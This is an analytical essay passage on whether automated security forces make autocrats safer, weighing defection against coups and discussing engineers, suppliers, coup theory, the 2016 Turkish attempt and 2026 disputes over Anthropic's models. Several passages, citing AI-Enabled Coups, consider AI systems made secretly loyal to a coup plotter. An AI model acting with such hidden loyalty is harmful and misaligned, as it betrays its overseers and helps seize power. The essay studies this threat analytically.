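That reply complicates premise 3, that the machines need a small human staff. A few dozen people may run a system on a given day, but to be sure of finding that many, the ruler may have to keep a far larger group content, or at least in the country. He would then still depend on more than a handful of people, though most of them would have no access to anything that could hurt him.

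The Russian measures are good evidence that the Kremlin thought it needed IT workers, but much weaker evidence that it feared them. A country at war and under sanctions needs programmers for its banks, telephone networks and arms factories. The waivers of September 2022 also covered some employees of banks, telecoms operators and major media companies, which looks more like an attempt to keep the country running than a concession to the people who maintain the police's software. The deferments also gave the state a hold over IT workers, because they were for employees of accredited firms and a programmer who quit could lose his.

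The size of a concession may indicate how serious a threat prompted it. The Honduran military controlled its own budget and leadership posts, which made it harder for any later government to restrain. Russian IT workers got cheaper mortgages and were excused from fighting. These benefits were valuable, but they gave the workers no say in who ruled Russia or ran its security services.

Gunitsky and Schneier's inference is easier to test if one separates *scarcity* from *access*. An engineer is scarce if the ruler would struggle to replace him, which gives him bargaining power. He has access if he can currently change or stop the system, which lets him disable or distort it even if the ruler could quickly replace him. A leading expert on drone batteries may never touch the command software, while a junior administrator with wide permissions may be easy to replace but very dangerous. The Russian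 evidence concerns scarcity, and the story of the delayed alerts concerns access. There seems to be no documented case of engineers using such access to help remove an autocrat, though few autocrats have depended on such systems for long.

Being hard to replace or having access to the machines does not make someone want to rule. For engineers who dislike their ruler and can find work abroad, leaving is easier than a coup, and many Russian engineers left in 2022. Those who hated the regime most were presumably among the most likely to go, which would leave the ruler with a smaller but more docile staff. Closing the border would keep more engineers in the country, but it would give some of them a stronger reason to want him gone.

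### Whether engineers could take power

The obvious objection to the praetorian comparison is that engineers lack arms, cohesion and a public following. The praetorians carried weapons and lived together in a camp on the edge of Rome. Software engineers work for different firms and agencies, may never have met, and are unknown to the public. If thirty of them grounded the ruler's drones, it is hard to see why the army, the ministries or the central bank would obey them.

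A defender of Gunitsky and Schneier can reply that the engineers only need to ally with a commander, who already has these things. The doctors in Ben Ali's 1987 coup in Tunisia had no troops or following and did not expect to govern, but their medical judgement gave the takeover its legal form. Engineers could play a similar part for a general, and they could also affect the fighting.

The reply does show that engineers could matter without ruling, but it makes them helpers to the ruler's old rivals rather than new rivals, because the person who takes power is still a general or a minister. Their help matters most to a commander who could not win without it, perhaps because he has too few troops to beat the palace guard unless the guard's machines fail. Engineers could just as easily side with the ruler and ground the commander's machines.

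### Suppliers and the power to cut off service

Suppliers provide the models, parts, computing and connections that a regime does not produce itself. How quickly they can hurt a ruler depends on what they supply. If he uses a model in someone else's data centre, or steers drones through someone else's satellites, he can lose the service at once. If he runs a copy of the model on his own computers, the supplier can deny him only improvements and support. If a supplier stops sending spare parts, the force shrinks gradually as machines break.

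Gunitsky expects most autocracies to rent their most advanced systems from abroad because they cannot build them. For instance, OpenAI and Oracle are to operate a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi that is central to the UAE's plans for AI. Rulers have often preferred foreign guards because they have no local faction to support, but these suppliers are subject to American law.

The US government showed how fast such a service can stop on 12 June 2026, when it issued an export-control order requiring Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company disabled both models for every customer because it could not tell Americans from foreigners,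 as Schneier (2026) explains in *Essays*. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the shutdown also reached partner platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock.

The US government worried that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen exposed only minor, already known software flaws, but complied. On 26 June the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

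The controls lasted eighteen days, the same length as the occupation of central Cairo that preceded Mubarak's fall. A business can usually survive an interruption of that length, but a ruler facing a revolt might not. Anthropic's other models stayed available, though, so customers could have switched if their systems allowed it. There is also no sign that an autocrat's security force depended on the two models, or that Washington meant the order as pressure on a foreign ruler.

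The supplier's own government imposed this cut-off against the supplier's wishes. A ruler who has made friends with a company's executives can therefore still be cut off by the state that regulates them. Buying from a second American company would not necessarily protect him either. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners that same month, at the government's request.

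### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, as a supplier, also came into dispute with the Pentagon when it refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which required military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. These details come from Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

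On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. Her order left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion under a broader law, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). That law covers anyone capable of "denying, disrupting, or manipulating" a technology, and the government did not have to show malicious intent.

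Pentagon officials argued that Anthropic's open restrictions on Claude left commanders unsure whether the model would perform a lawful task when they needed it. They did not claim that Anthropic had secretly tampered with the model. A supplier that builds limits into its product can therefore create some of the same uncertainty as a wavering regiment, without making any threat.

OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Yet Homeland Security Newswire's *From Oversight to Coercion* recounts that a week after the ban the military was still using Anthropic's Claude to select targets in Iran. A likely reason, given in an essay in the magazine Palladium, is that military planning software such as Project Maven is hard to customise or replace without its developers. Google helped to build Maven before Palantir took it over and Anthropic's technology supplemented it. A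 ruler with a similar system might depend on a company whose name is not on his contract.

Suppliers can also use their position to charge more. Palladium reports that SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled during the Iran war over the subscription for controlling drones, and that each drone ended up costing twice as much as a result.

The dispute also suggests how badly a government can misunderstand a supplier's technology. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", according to Mondaq. Most autocrats could call on far fewer technical staff than the Pentagon has, and their advisers may be afraid to tell them that they have misunderstood something.

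These American cases are a fair guide to technical dependence in an autocracy, but a poor one to what a supplier there could get away with. The time it takes to cut off a service or replace software does not depend much on the political system. But Anthropic could refuse, criticise the government publicly and sue it, while a domestic supplier who did that in an autocracy might lose his company or his freedom. He would therefore have less bargaining power than Anthropic. A foreign supplier would be beyond the ruler's reach and might have more. Trump also did not depend on Claude to stay in office, so neither side was bargaining over the survival of a regime.

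### Which group holds which power

The table gives a rough judgement for a partly automated force.

| Group | Redirect | Disable | Distort | Bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders | Yes, if their orders need no further approval | Yes, by ordering the machines to stand down | Partly, through their reports | Yes |
| Operators | Only their own machines, briefly | Yes, if enough of them act together | A little | Uncertain |
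| Engineers | Uncertain | Yes, if they have access | Yes, if they have access | Yes, mostly by threatening to leave |
| Suppliers | Uncertain | Quickly for hosted services, slowly for parts | Uncertain | Yes, especially from abroad |

Operators' bargaining power is uncertain because it depends on timing. The ruler can train replacements in a quiet year but not during a revolt, when a few dozen operators who stopped work together could demand a great deal. They would have to trust him to keep his promises afterwards, because no court would enforce them.

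Engineers' ability to redirect the force depends on how much one of them can change without a colleague noticing, and on whether the machines would then do anything politically useful. Making drones ignore the ruler is easier than making them hold a capital for a week, because holding it requires someone to keep directing them. Engineers might avoid that difficulty by making the machines secretly loyal to someone else, a possibility that *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) raises.

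Suppliers who control updates might in principle be able to redirect a force too, but a foreign company would still need allies in the country to take over the government. A supplier could also seriously distort what the ruler reads if its model summarises his intelligence reports, but not if it only sells him drone motors. None of the American disputes involved either kind of interference, so they provide no evidence of how often a supplier would try it or how soon a customer would find out.

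## Why a small plot is easier to start and may still fail

Premise 5 of the exchange argument is that a small group can conspire more easily than a large one. This is mostly true of keeping a plot secret, but much less clearly true of seizing power, because plotters who reach the palace undetected still have to deal with everyone else who is armed.

### Keeping the secret

Suppose that each person who joins a plot has a 5 percent chance of informing on it, whatever the others do. (This figure is invented for illustration.) A plot of *n* people then stays secret with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is about 8 percent for 50 people and about 77 percent for five. The smaller plot is roughly ten times as likely to stay secret.

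But a ruler can watch five people far more closely than 50. If he has 500 secret policemen, he has one for every hundred of his 50,000 enforcers, but five for each of 100 controllers. Suppose this raises each plotter's chance of giving the plot away from 5 to 30 percent. A plot of five then stays secret with probability 0.7⁵, or 17 percent, down from 77 percent but still twice the large plot's chance. To bring the small plot down to 8 percent as well, the ruler has to raise each plotter's chance of giving it away to about 40 percent. That is about the chance that at least one of ten members of the large plot gives it away, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.6.

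A ruler might manage 40 percent with engineers, whose messages he can read and whose work the system can log. That seems harder with generals, who can talk on a walk and whose bodyguards may be loyal to them. He also has to trust the people watching, since a secret police chief who finds a plot can join it.

The calculation treats each plotter's decision to inform as independent of the others', which is unrealistic because they are all judging the same ruler's prospects. Suppose there is an even chance that he looks likely to fall, in which case nobody informs, and an even chance that he looks secure, in which case each plotter informs with probability 10 percent. Each plotter's average chance of informing is still 5 percent, but the plot of 50 now stays secret about half the time and the plot of five about 80 percent of the time. The small plot is now less than twice as likely to stay secret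 as the large one, down from ten times as likely.

Other kinds of dependence hurt large plots more. A plotter who thinks somebody else is about to confess has a reason to confess first, and in a plot of 50 he has more people to worry about. The fiftieth recruit also has less to gain than one of five plotters who divide the ministries among themselves. People who refuse to join can inform too, so the risk depends on how many people the plotters approach. A commander who can order machines to move does not have to sound out his colonels, and this may help him more than having fewer partners.

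Historical records give only a rough idea of how often plots leak. The political scientist Patrick McGowan counted 80 successful coups, 108 failed attempts and 139 coup plots in 48 African states between 1956 and 2001, according to the Wilson Quarterly. If the 139 were plots that never reached an attempt, about two in five of the conspiracies he recorded stopped before that point. The true share could be higher or lower, because nobody records a plot that its members quietly drop, and rulers sometimes invent plots as an excuse to arrest their rivals.

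A plot can stay secret long enough for its leaders to act and still fail. In the same figures, 108 of the 188 attempts failed.

### Joining the side that will win

The political scientist Naunihal Singh offers an explanation of why some coup attempts fail in his 2014 book *Seizing Power*. He writes on the political science site Good Authority that he spent 300 hours talking to participants in ten coup attempts in Ghana and analysed every attempt he could find worldwide from 1950 to 2000. His data contain 471 attempts, of which 238 succeeded.

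Singh thinks that most officers in a coup care more about who will win than about who should. They do not want to fire on men from their own army or lose their soldiers in a hopeless fight. Each commander therefore wants to join the winning side, which is the side most other commanders join, so each has to guess what the others will do. Game theorists call this a coordination game. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh models it on a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different outings. Rebels and loyalists likewise disagree about who should rule, but both would rather be on the same side than fight.

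Such a game has more than one stable outcome. If every commander expects the ruler to survive, they all obey him and he survives, even if most of them dislike him. The plotters win if the commanders all expect them to. The plotters must therefore convince the commanders that the coup will succeed. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, recounts that Singh calls this "making a fact". The plotters seize the national broadcaster and announce that the army is already with them. If nobody contradicts them, commanders start to take their side.

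On this account, a coup does not need most of the army. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, gives the example of a plotter with a tenth of the forces. The other nine-tenths may all prefer the old ruler, but each may stay quiet if none of them knows that the others do too.

Singh's main statistical evidence is that coup attempts succeed more often when the ringleader has a higher rank, a conclusion Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. Singh sorts attempts into those from the top of the army, usually led by generals; the middle, led by majors and colonels; and the bottom, led by captains, junior officers and enlisted men. Generals have the connections to control what other officers hear, so they can make a coup's outcome look already decided.

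In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) examined 477 military coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, counting a coup as successful if the plotters held power for ten days. They classified coup leaders by whether they belonged to the political elite, not simply by rank.

| Who led the attempt | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Elite officers, such as service chiefs and members of a ruling junta | 76.4% |
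| Officers outside the political elite | 29% |

Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt carried out a coup of each kind. He was an outsider when he led the 1952 coup, but he sat on the ruling junta by 1954, when he pushed aside General Naguib, so Albrecht and colleagues count the second coup as an elite one.

These figures do not prove Singh's explanation. Sutton points out that senior officers may win because they have more troops and weapons, rather than because people believe them. In an automated force, an engineer with access to a drone fleet may have quite a lot of firepower but almost none of a general's connections and reputation, so his chances in a coup depend on which explanation is right.

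Success rates are also a poor guide to how automation would change the danger of a coup. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters act as soon as their chance of success justifies the risk of execution. The success rate of about one-half would then reflect how much risk plotters will take, not how strong regimes are. If he is right, automation that made coups easier to win might lead to many more attempts while the success rate stayed near one-half.

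### Luttwak's key points

The strategist Edward Luttwak, who published *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* in 1968, puts more weight on what the plotters physically control. He thinks a coup works when a small group inside the state quickly takes a few key places and people and neutralises the forces that could stop it. His first rule in *Why Turkey's Coup d'État Failed* (2016) is that the plotters must seize the head of government before doing anything else. His second is that mobile forces outside the plot must be immobilised or too far away to intervene.

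Some evidence supports the first rule. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, collected data on what happened to leaders during coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that coups were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader. The causation may partly run the other way, since plotters who are already winning can capture him more easily.

Singh replies to Luttwak that a coup is not much like a battle. Both sides want to govern the country afterwards, and they usually surrender or flee when things go badly instead of fighting to the death. But the two accounts overlap, because capturing a ruler is also a way of persuading everyone that he has lost. When German officers tried to kill Hitler and seize power in July 1944, they told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them. Orbach writes that this influenced many officers while Hitler's fate was unclear. After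 Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, even earlier supporters of the plot began to desert it. Because the plotters had failed to kill Hitler, the key person in Luttwak's account, they could not bring about the change in expectations that Singh describes.

### Units that cannot wait and see

Singh's theory is about people who can hesitate. Suppose some of the units around the capital are machines, which follow whoever controls them, and the rest are still human.

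If each of ten brigades would join a coup once three others had, a colonel who rebels with one brigade gets no support and ends up in prison. But if three of the ten are replaced with machine brigades that answer to a single general, he can rebel with three, and the other seven join as soon as their commanders see this. He does not have to persuade anyone to go first, which is the hardest part of a coup. If the ruler keeps control of the machine brigades, however, the change helps him instead. Every human commander knows that three brigades will fight for the ruler, and most would presumably want more brigades on their side before they rebelled.

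So machines that cannot choose sides make a coup easier for a plot that includes the right controllers and harder for any plot that doesn't, however small it is.

The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 shows how a rebel commander would gain from machines certain to attack. The plotters were at the top of the state and had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance from the parliament building in Moscow. Yeltsin's side spread word that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were leaving them. By Orbach's account, the plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey, and cancelled the attack on the parliament at the last moment. With such machines, they would not have had that reason to hesitate, though they might still have feared what the rest of the army would do the next morning.

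Machines could also make a coup bloodier. The officers Singh interviewed were reluctant to sacrifice their men to a lost cause, and this is one reason coups usually involve little fighting. A general has less reason to give up when he is losing drones instead of men. If he keeps fighting after human soldiers would have given up, the other side has to defeat him by force, and Luttwak's questions about who holds which weapons and where become more important.

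But a plotter who uses machines may find it harder to start a rush to the winning side. When a brigade of soldiers takes over a bridge, other officers can infer that its commander and many of his men have picked a side. If they see drones over the palace instead, they learn only that somebody has access to the drones, who could be the army chief or an engineer who will lose his access within the hour. Cautious officers might wait to find out, and a plot that depends on speed can fail while they wait.

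Davidson discusses a different kind of machine that does nothing in a constitutional crisis. He suggests that secret loyalty to the plotter in 10 percent of the AI systems could be enough if the other 90 percent default to inaction. This seems right if no human units remain. If some do, the machines' inaction helps whichever side has more soldiers nearby, which may be the ruler's.

### Turkey, July 2016

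The attempt to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey is a useful test because the plotters had few people but very powerful equipment. Turkey was not clearly an autocracy, though. *How do Military Coups Fail?* (Hughes, 2016) describes the government as democratically elected but increasingly authoritarian.

*Failed Coup Attempt in Turkey* (Kozak, Pavlik and Cafarella, 2016) reports that shortly before midnight on 15 July, soldiers and gendarmes seized Istanbul's main airport, the bridges over the Bosphorus and the headquarters of the general staff in Ankara. Air force jets struck the intelligence agency's headquarters and other government buildings, and bombs hit the parliament. In a column soon afterwards, Luttwak guessed that fewer than 2,000 people took an active part. The authorities detained more than 6,000 soldiers within days, but Al-Monitor (2016) reports that about 4,000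 of them were conscripts, many of whom may not have known they were taking part in a coup.

The plotters in Turkey's failed coup included many senior officers but not the top commanders. The detainees included 118 generals, about a third of all the generals in the armed forces, though not all of them were necessarily guilty. According to The Nation's *Why Turkey’s Coup Failed*, the plotters tried to persuade the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, to join them, then tried to force him, and held him hostage when he refused. The principal force commanders also stayed out. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) lists among the causes of failure that the plotters were acting outside the chain of command and so could not muster enough of the army.

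The plotters also failed to reach President Erdoğan in time. DW suggests the night might have gone quite differently if the helicopter team sent to get him had arrived a few minutes earlier. Instead, he spoke to the country by video call on an iPhone. The plotters had taken over the state broadcaster TRT and the private channel CNN Türk, a sound move under Singh's theory, but they could not cut off every channel and phone. Crowds surrounded their tanks, police and loyal units fought them, and at least 290 people died.

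The Turkish plotters may also have moved before they had coordinated. Jamestown Foundation's *Turkey's Failed Coup* cites speculation that they rushed because of rumours that mass arrests were planned for 16 July. If so, the secrecy problem damaged the plot without any plotter having to inform on it.

Orbach thinks Turkey is evidence against Singh's view that street demonstrations are unlikely to stop a coup and that the plotters' broadcast matters a great deal. A defender of Singh could answer that the plotters' message was not credible because the president was on television contradicting it, and that most of the army had already declined to join. The crowds, the police and the loyal units all acted on the same night, so it is hard to tell whether the plotters would have failed without the crowds. But the crowds did make it obvious to any undecided officer that the coup's success was not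 yet settled.

If much of the Turkish army had consisted of machines, some of these causes of failure would have disappeared and others would have remained.

| Cause of failure | Effect of automation |
|---|---|
| Most units did not join | Removes it only for units the machines replace, and only if the plotters control those machines |
| Conscripts gave up when they met resistance | Removes it for tasks machines can do |
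| Crowds surrounded the tanks | Largely removes it, if the machines will fire |
| The president escaped | Leaves it, though drones might search faster |
| The president could still reach the public | Leaves it, though fewer of his listeners could do anything about it |
| Fear of arrest forced an early start | Leaves it, and better surveillance may worsen it |

The first row matters most, and with machines the outcome would have depended on whose orders they followed. If they had answered only to the established chain of command, the rebel officers would have had no tanks or jets, and a plot of fewer than 2,000 people would probably have been over in an hour. If they had answered to whoever held the general staff headquarters, the plotters might have gained control of most of the army shortly after seizing the building. In the human army, rebel officers could take their own units with them,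 but seizing the headquarters did not give them anyone else's.

Akar's refusal would also have mattered less if the machines needed only his authorisation. A human commander can ignore an order from a general he knows to be a hostage, but a machine might have no way to tell that the general was being coerced. A ruler could reduce this danger by requiring several people's consent.

### Protest as a signal to plotters

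The risks of revolt and coup are linked, because protest can help plotters to act. Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, model a ruler who faces discontented citizens and an elite whose members might overthrow him. Each member of the elite has a private estimate of how weak the ruler is but does not know what the others think, and acting alone would be disastrous. A large protest combines what many citizens know about the ruler, and each member of the elite sees it and knows that the others have seen it too.

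Casper and Tyson conclude that elites "overreact" to protest. A general who sees 100,000 people in the main square treats the crowd as stronger evidence about the ruler than it is, because he expects the other generals to act on it too. Their model also implies that protest helps plotters more where the media are free, because more people learn of it, and in their data protests did have a stronger effect on coups in those countries.

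*Riots and the Window of Opportunity for Coup Plotters* gives some evidence that the protests cause the coups. A correlation alone would be weak evidence, because a failing government may provoke both. The study therefore used rainfall, which affects whether people riot but which plotters can't control, to isolate part of the variation in protest. In 39 sub-Saharan African countries between 1990 and 2007, urban uprisings linked to rainfall made a coup attempt more likely. The method assumes that rainfall affects coups only through protest, which could be wrong if a bad harvest also leaves the government unable to pay its soldiers.

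Singh disagrees about the role of public opinion. He describes coups as almost entirely internal to the military, and found no relationship between coup attempts and economic growth, his rough proxy for public satisfaction with the government. But officers who don't care what a crowd wants can still learn something from its presence. Casper and Tyson's claim requires only that a general wonders how the other generals interpret the crowd, which fits Singh's view of coups quite well.

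Automation could reduce both of the ruler's dangers at once if Casper and Tyson are right. If cameras and drones keep people off the streets, his enforcers will face fewer crowds, and generals who dislike him will lose a chance to learn from a protest that others are ready to move. This is a serious problem for the exchange argument, according to which the danger from insiders remains or grows as the danger from the crowd falls. The effect may be modest in a country where the ruler already censors the news, because protest is a weaker signal there.

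The best reply is that protest is useful mainly to people who cannot safely talk to one another. Twenty commanders spread over a country may need a mass protest as a signal to act. Five controllers who have already agreed to act do not need that signal, and if they can redirect enough machines to hold the capital, they need much less help from the other commanders. In that case, automation would remove the signal but also make it less necessary. Ben Ali took power in 1987 without a protest to signal the moment. Plotters can also coordinate around other public events that surveillance cannot prevent, such as a lost war, a ruler's stroke, or a massacre by his own machines.

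The reply holds only to the extent that the machines can win without the human units. While a ruler still has 30,000 soldiers near the capital, the five controllers need those soldiers to join them or stay in their barracks, and without a crowd outside they may struggle to convince anyone that he is finished. The risks of mass defection and of a coup could well both fall. If he has only a few hundred soldiers left, the lack of a crowd would protect him very little. None of the research on protest and coups can show where between those two cases the change would come, because every army in it consisted of people.

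## When the exchange lowers a ruler's total risk

Automation makes a ruler safer if it lowers his risk of mass defection by more than it raises his risk of a coup. Political scientists have formal theories of how both risks depend on the army a ruler chooses. Those theories are about human soldiers, so applying them to machines is an extension that the theorists did not make.

### A general who inherits the ruler's enemies

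McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, describe a game between a ruler and a general. Whoever is in power faces an outside threat of size *T*, either a foreign army or a rebellion at home. The ruler picks the general and gives him resources. The general's strength, *s*, is his competence multiplied by those resources. The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup.

The palace defences have a strength of 1, so a general's coup succeeds with probability *s*/(*s* + 1). Whether he stays loyal or takes power, he must fight the outside threat, which he beats with probability *s*/(*s* + *T*). Ruling is worth 1 to him, his present position is worth *b*, and losing to either opponent is worth nothing. Attempting a coup also reduces his expected value by *c*, whether or not it succeeds. So he expects *b* × *s*/(*s* + *T*) from loyalty and *s*/(*s* + 1) × *s*/(*s* + *T*)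 − *c* from a coup.

McMahon and Slantchev draw their graphs with *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.30. With these values, a general of strength 4 who faces a threat of size 1 expects a payoff of 0.20 from loyalty and 0.34 from a coup, so he rebels. Against a threat of size 4, he expects 0.125 from loyalty and 0.10 from a coup, so he stays loyal. Power is less worth seizing in this case because he would have only an even chance of surviving the threat.

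If the ruler knows the size of the threat, no coup happens in this game. He keeps the general's force small enough that the general stays loyal, even if it is then too small to meet the threat. Coups happen when the general knows how large the threat is and the ruler has to guess. If the ruler wrongly expects a large rebellion, he gives the general a large force, and the general, knowing the rebellion is small, uses it against him.

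Suppose machines replace some of the soldiers, and cameras keep so many people off the streets that the threat, *T*, falls from 4 to 1. The general then has less to fear from taking power, so the ruler must cut the general's strength from 4 to about 2.2 to keep him loyal. The ruler still gains, because the smaller force beats the smaller threat 69 percent of the time, up from 50 percent. But he gains only if he knows that the threat has shrunk. Surveillance that reports directly to him would help him learn this, though engineers could delay or alter its reports.

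The ruler's total risk also depends on the kind of machine. McMahon and Slantchev assume that resources are equally useful against an outside threat and in a coup, but they concede that submarines and fighter jets may be of little use in a coup. The plotters in Turkey's failed 2016 coup did use jets. A ruler would want machines that can defeat a crowd but not a palace guard. Such machines look hard to get, since armed drones that can clear a square can probably also surround a palace.

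They also mention that a very large and complicated army may be too unwieldy for any general to organise for a coup, which could explain why the Soviet, Chinese and North Korean armies stayed out of politics. They think such cases are exceptional. But if they are right about those three armies, a ruler who replaces a huge army with machines run by a small staff loses some protection against coups, perhaps without realising it.

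### Soldiers who know they are needed

*Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) models what soldiers can extract from a government that depends on them. The government decides how far to rely on soldiers against its opponents and whether to defy their demands, and the soldiers decide whether to intervene. The outcome depends on *x*, how indispensable the soldiers are.

*Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (Svolik 2012) sets out three possible results, which depend on *x*. In one, *x* is low and the ruler controls the army. In another, *x* is very high, and the army gets whatever it wants and hardly needs to stage a coup. In 1936 the Cuban president, Miguel Mariano Gómez, criticised the military budget and vetoed a bill to expand the army's role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach him, and Congress agreed because it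 expected a coup if it refused.

Between these extremes, the two sides bargain by taking risks. The army threatens to intervene, and the government tests whether the threat is real. Pakistan's elected prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, won such a test in 1998, when he was popular and forced the army chief to resign. In 1999, after Sharif's popularity had waned, he tried to dismiss the next chief, Pervez Musharraf, and the army deposed him. Svolik expects open intervention in this middle range, so the risk of a coup first rises with *x* and then falls.

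If machines can do the soldiers' work against crowds, they lower *x*, and whether that helps the ruler depends on where he starts. A ruler in Sharif's position moves towards firm control. One in Gómez's position moves into the range where coups happen, so his risk rises before it falls. His generals can also anticipate the change. Svolik notes that soldiers who have won a privileged position try to keep it, and generals who expect to lose their leverage in five years have a reason to use it now. Comparing a ruler's risk before and after automation would miss this danger, because it exists only during the transition.

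A ruler who already keeps his army weak probably has the most to gain from automating internal security. Tunisia's presidents called out the army against a strike in 1978 and riots in 1984 and 2008, and sent it back to barracks each time. They accepted the risk that a very large uprising might overwhelm the police. One did in January 2011, and the army chief of staff, General Rachid Ammar, defied Ben Ali's order to help. Machines might have made up for the police's weakness without strengthening Ben Ali's generals. However, whoever ran the machines would then have had a high *x* and could have started bargaining too.

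### An army with a future after the ruler

In Paine's model, the army can also stand aside. The ruler chooses between a competent army and a less capable one with personal ties to him. The army then defends him, stages a coup, or lets an uprising win. Roughly, it compares what it has under the ruler, what it could get by taking power, and *W*, the value it expects from life under whoever replaces him.

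A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so its *W* is high. Paine concludes that dictators fear competent armies more for this reason than for the danger of a coup. Even if such an army doesn't want to rule, it may see no reason to save the ruler. It will fight for him only against a radical movement that threatens everyone in the regime, so rulers choose competent armies only in narrow circumstances.

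McMahon and Slantchev disagree, and think a ruler should always hire the ablest general and limit his resources instead. The dispute comes largely from *W*. In their model, the general gets nothing if the outside threat wins, so he can never profit by letting it win. This assumption fits a war of annihilation better than it fits Egypt in 2011, where the generals could expect a democratic government to leave them most of their privileges, at least for a while. It also fits Syria better than Egypt. Svolik suggests that Syrian officers from the Alawi minority, the ruling Assad family's own group, feared that all Alawis would fall with the regime.

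Extending Paine's theory to machines means considering the *W* of their controllers, since it is people who have a stake in who governs next. Engineers probably have a high *W*, because even a revolutionary government will want working computers and few people will know what any particular engineer did. Operators who have killed protesters have a low *W* if the system has recorded who approved each shot. On this reasoning, engineers are a source of mass defection as well as of coups. They could stay at home during a revolt, which takes much less nerve than plotting a coup. Automation is a better exchange for a ruler whose controllers would fall with him, but people chosen because they have nowhere else to go may not be the best at keeping the machines running.

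### How much to automate

None of these theories says what share of a force a ruler should automate. An invented example can at least show what the answer depends on. Let *a* be the share of the coercive work that machines do, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the ruler's yearly risks are:

- mass defection: 0.06(1 − *a*)
- coup: 0.02 + 0.06*a*²

With no machines, the ruler has a 6 percent chance each year of falling to mass defection and a 2 percent chance of falling to a coup. Each enforcer he replaces with a machine lowers the risk of mass defection by the same amount. The coup risk rises slowly at first, because a plotter who controls a few machines still has to deal with all the human units. It rises faster later, when few human units are left to stop the plotter.

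The ruler's total risk is 8 percent a year with no automation, 6.5 percent when machines do half the work, and 8 percent again with full automation. (Adding the two risks ignores the small chance of both happening in the same year.) His chance of lasting ten years is about 43, 51 and 43 percent respectively. A coup becomes his main danger when machines do about 46 percent of the work, but his total risk keeps falling until they do half. Full automation replaces the entire risk of mass defection with an equal risk of a coup.

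The coefficient on *a*², which is 0.06 above, measures how much the machines help plotters. The table shows what happens when it changes.

| Coefficient | Best automated share | Yearly risk at that share | Ten-year survival at that share | Yearly risk if fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 4% | 66% | 4% |
| 0.06 | 0.5 | 6.5% | 51% | 8% |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 7.6% | 46% | 22% |

A coefficient of 0.02 might describe a ruler with *split control*, where no single person or office can direct the force alone. A plotter then has to recruit several people, any of whom might inform on him. A coefficient of 0.20 might describe a ruler whose whole machine force obeys one headquarters. Almost any automation beyond the first few units is a mistake for this ruler, and full automation would leave him about an 8 percent chance of lasting ten years.

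The best share to automate depends on the ruler's initial risk of mass defection. If that risk is 1 percent instead of 6, perhaps because the soldiers come from his own sect, the best share in the original example drops from a half to about a twelfth. If it is 12 percent, he should automate everything. His initial coup risk does not affect the best share, so a ruler with a 10 percent yearly risk from his generals should automate just as much as one with a 2 percent risk, unless the machines also weaken the generals.

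These answers depend heavily on the shape of the curves. The ruler in an earlier example needed 30,000 people to hold the capital and had 12,000 who would fire on any crowd. Machines would not help him much until they did the work of the other 18,000, or 60 percent of the total. Suppose his risk of mass defection stays at 6 percent until *a* reaches 0.6 and then drops to zero, while the coup risk behaves as before. His total risk is about 4.2 percent a year at 0.6, but 9.5 percent at one half, which was the best share in the original example. That is worse than with no machines at all. A ruler like this should either stay with people or automate quickly past the threshold, because if he runs out of money halfway, he will face more risk than when he started.

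### Why nobody has measured the coefficients

No autocracy has yet automated most of its crowd control, so there are no data on high levels of automation. Even if several had, differences in risk would be hard to detect. A researcher would need roughly 4,700 years of rule in each group to tell a yearly risk of 8 percent from one of 6.5 percent by the usual statistical standards. With fifty autocracies in each group, that would take more than ninety years.

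The risks rulers face before automating also differ greatly between countries. Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships*, found that soldiers took part in removing or installing about two of every three Latin American leaders between 1946 and 2008, while Eastern Europe's Communist regimes kept firm control of their armies for most of their existence. A single coefficient for all autocracies would therefore probably fit each of them poorly. Rulers also choose how much to automate, and those who fear being overthrown may automate more. Heavily automated regimes might then fall more often than others even if automation had made each of them safer.

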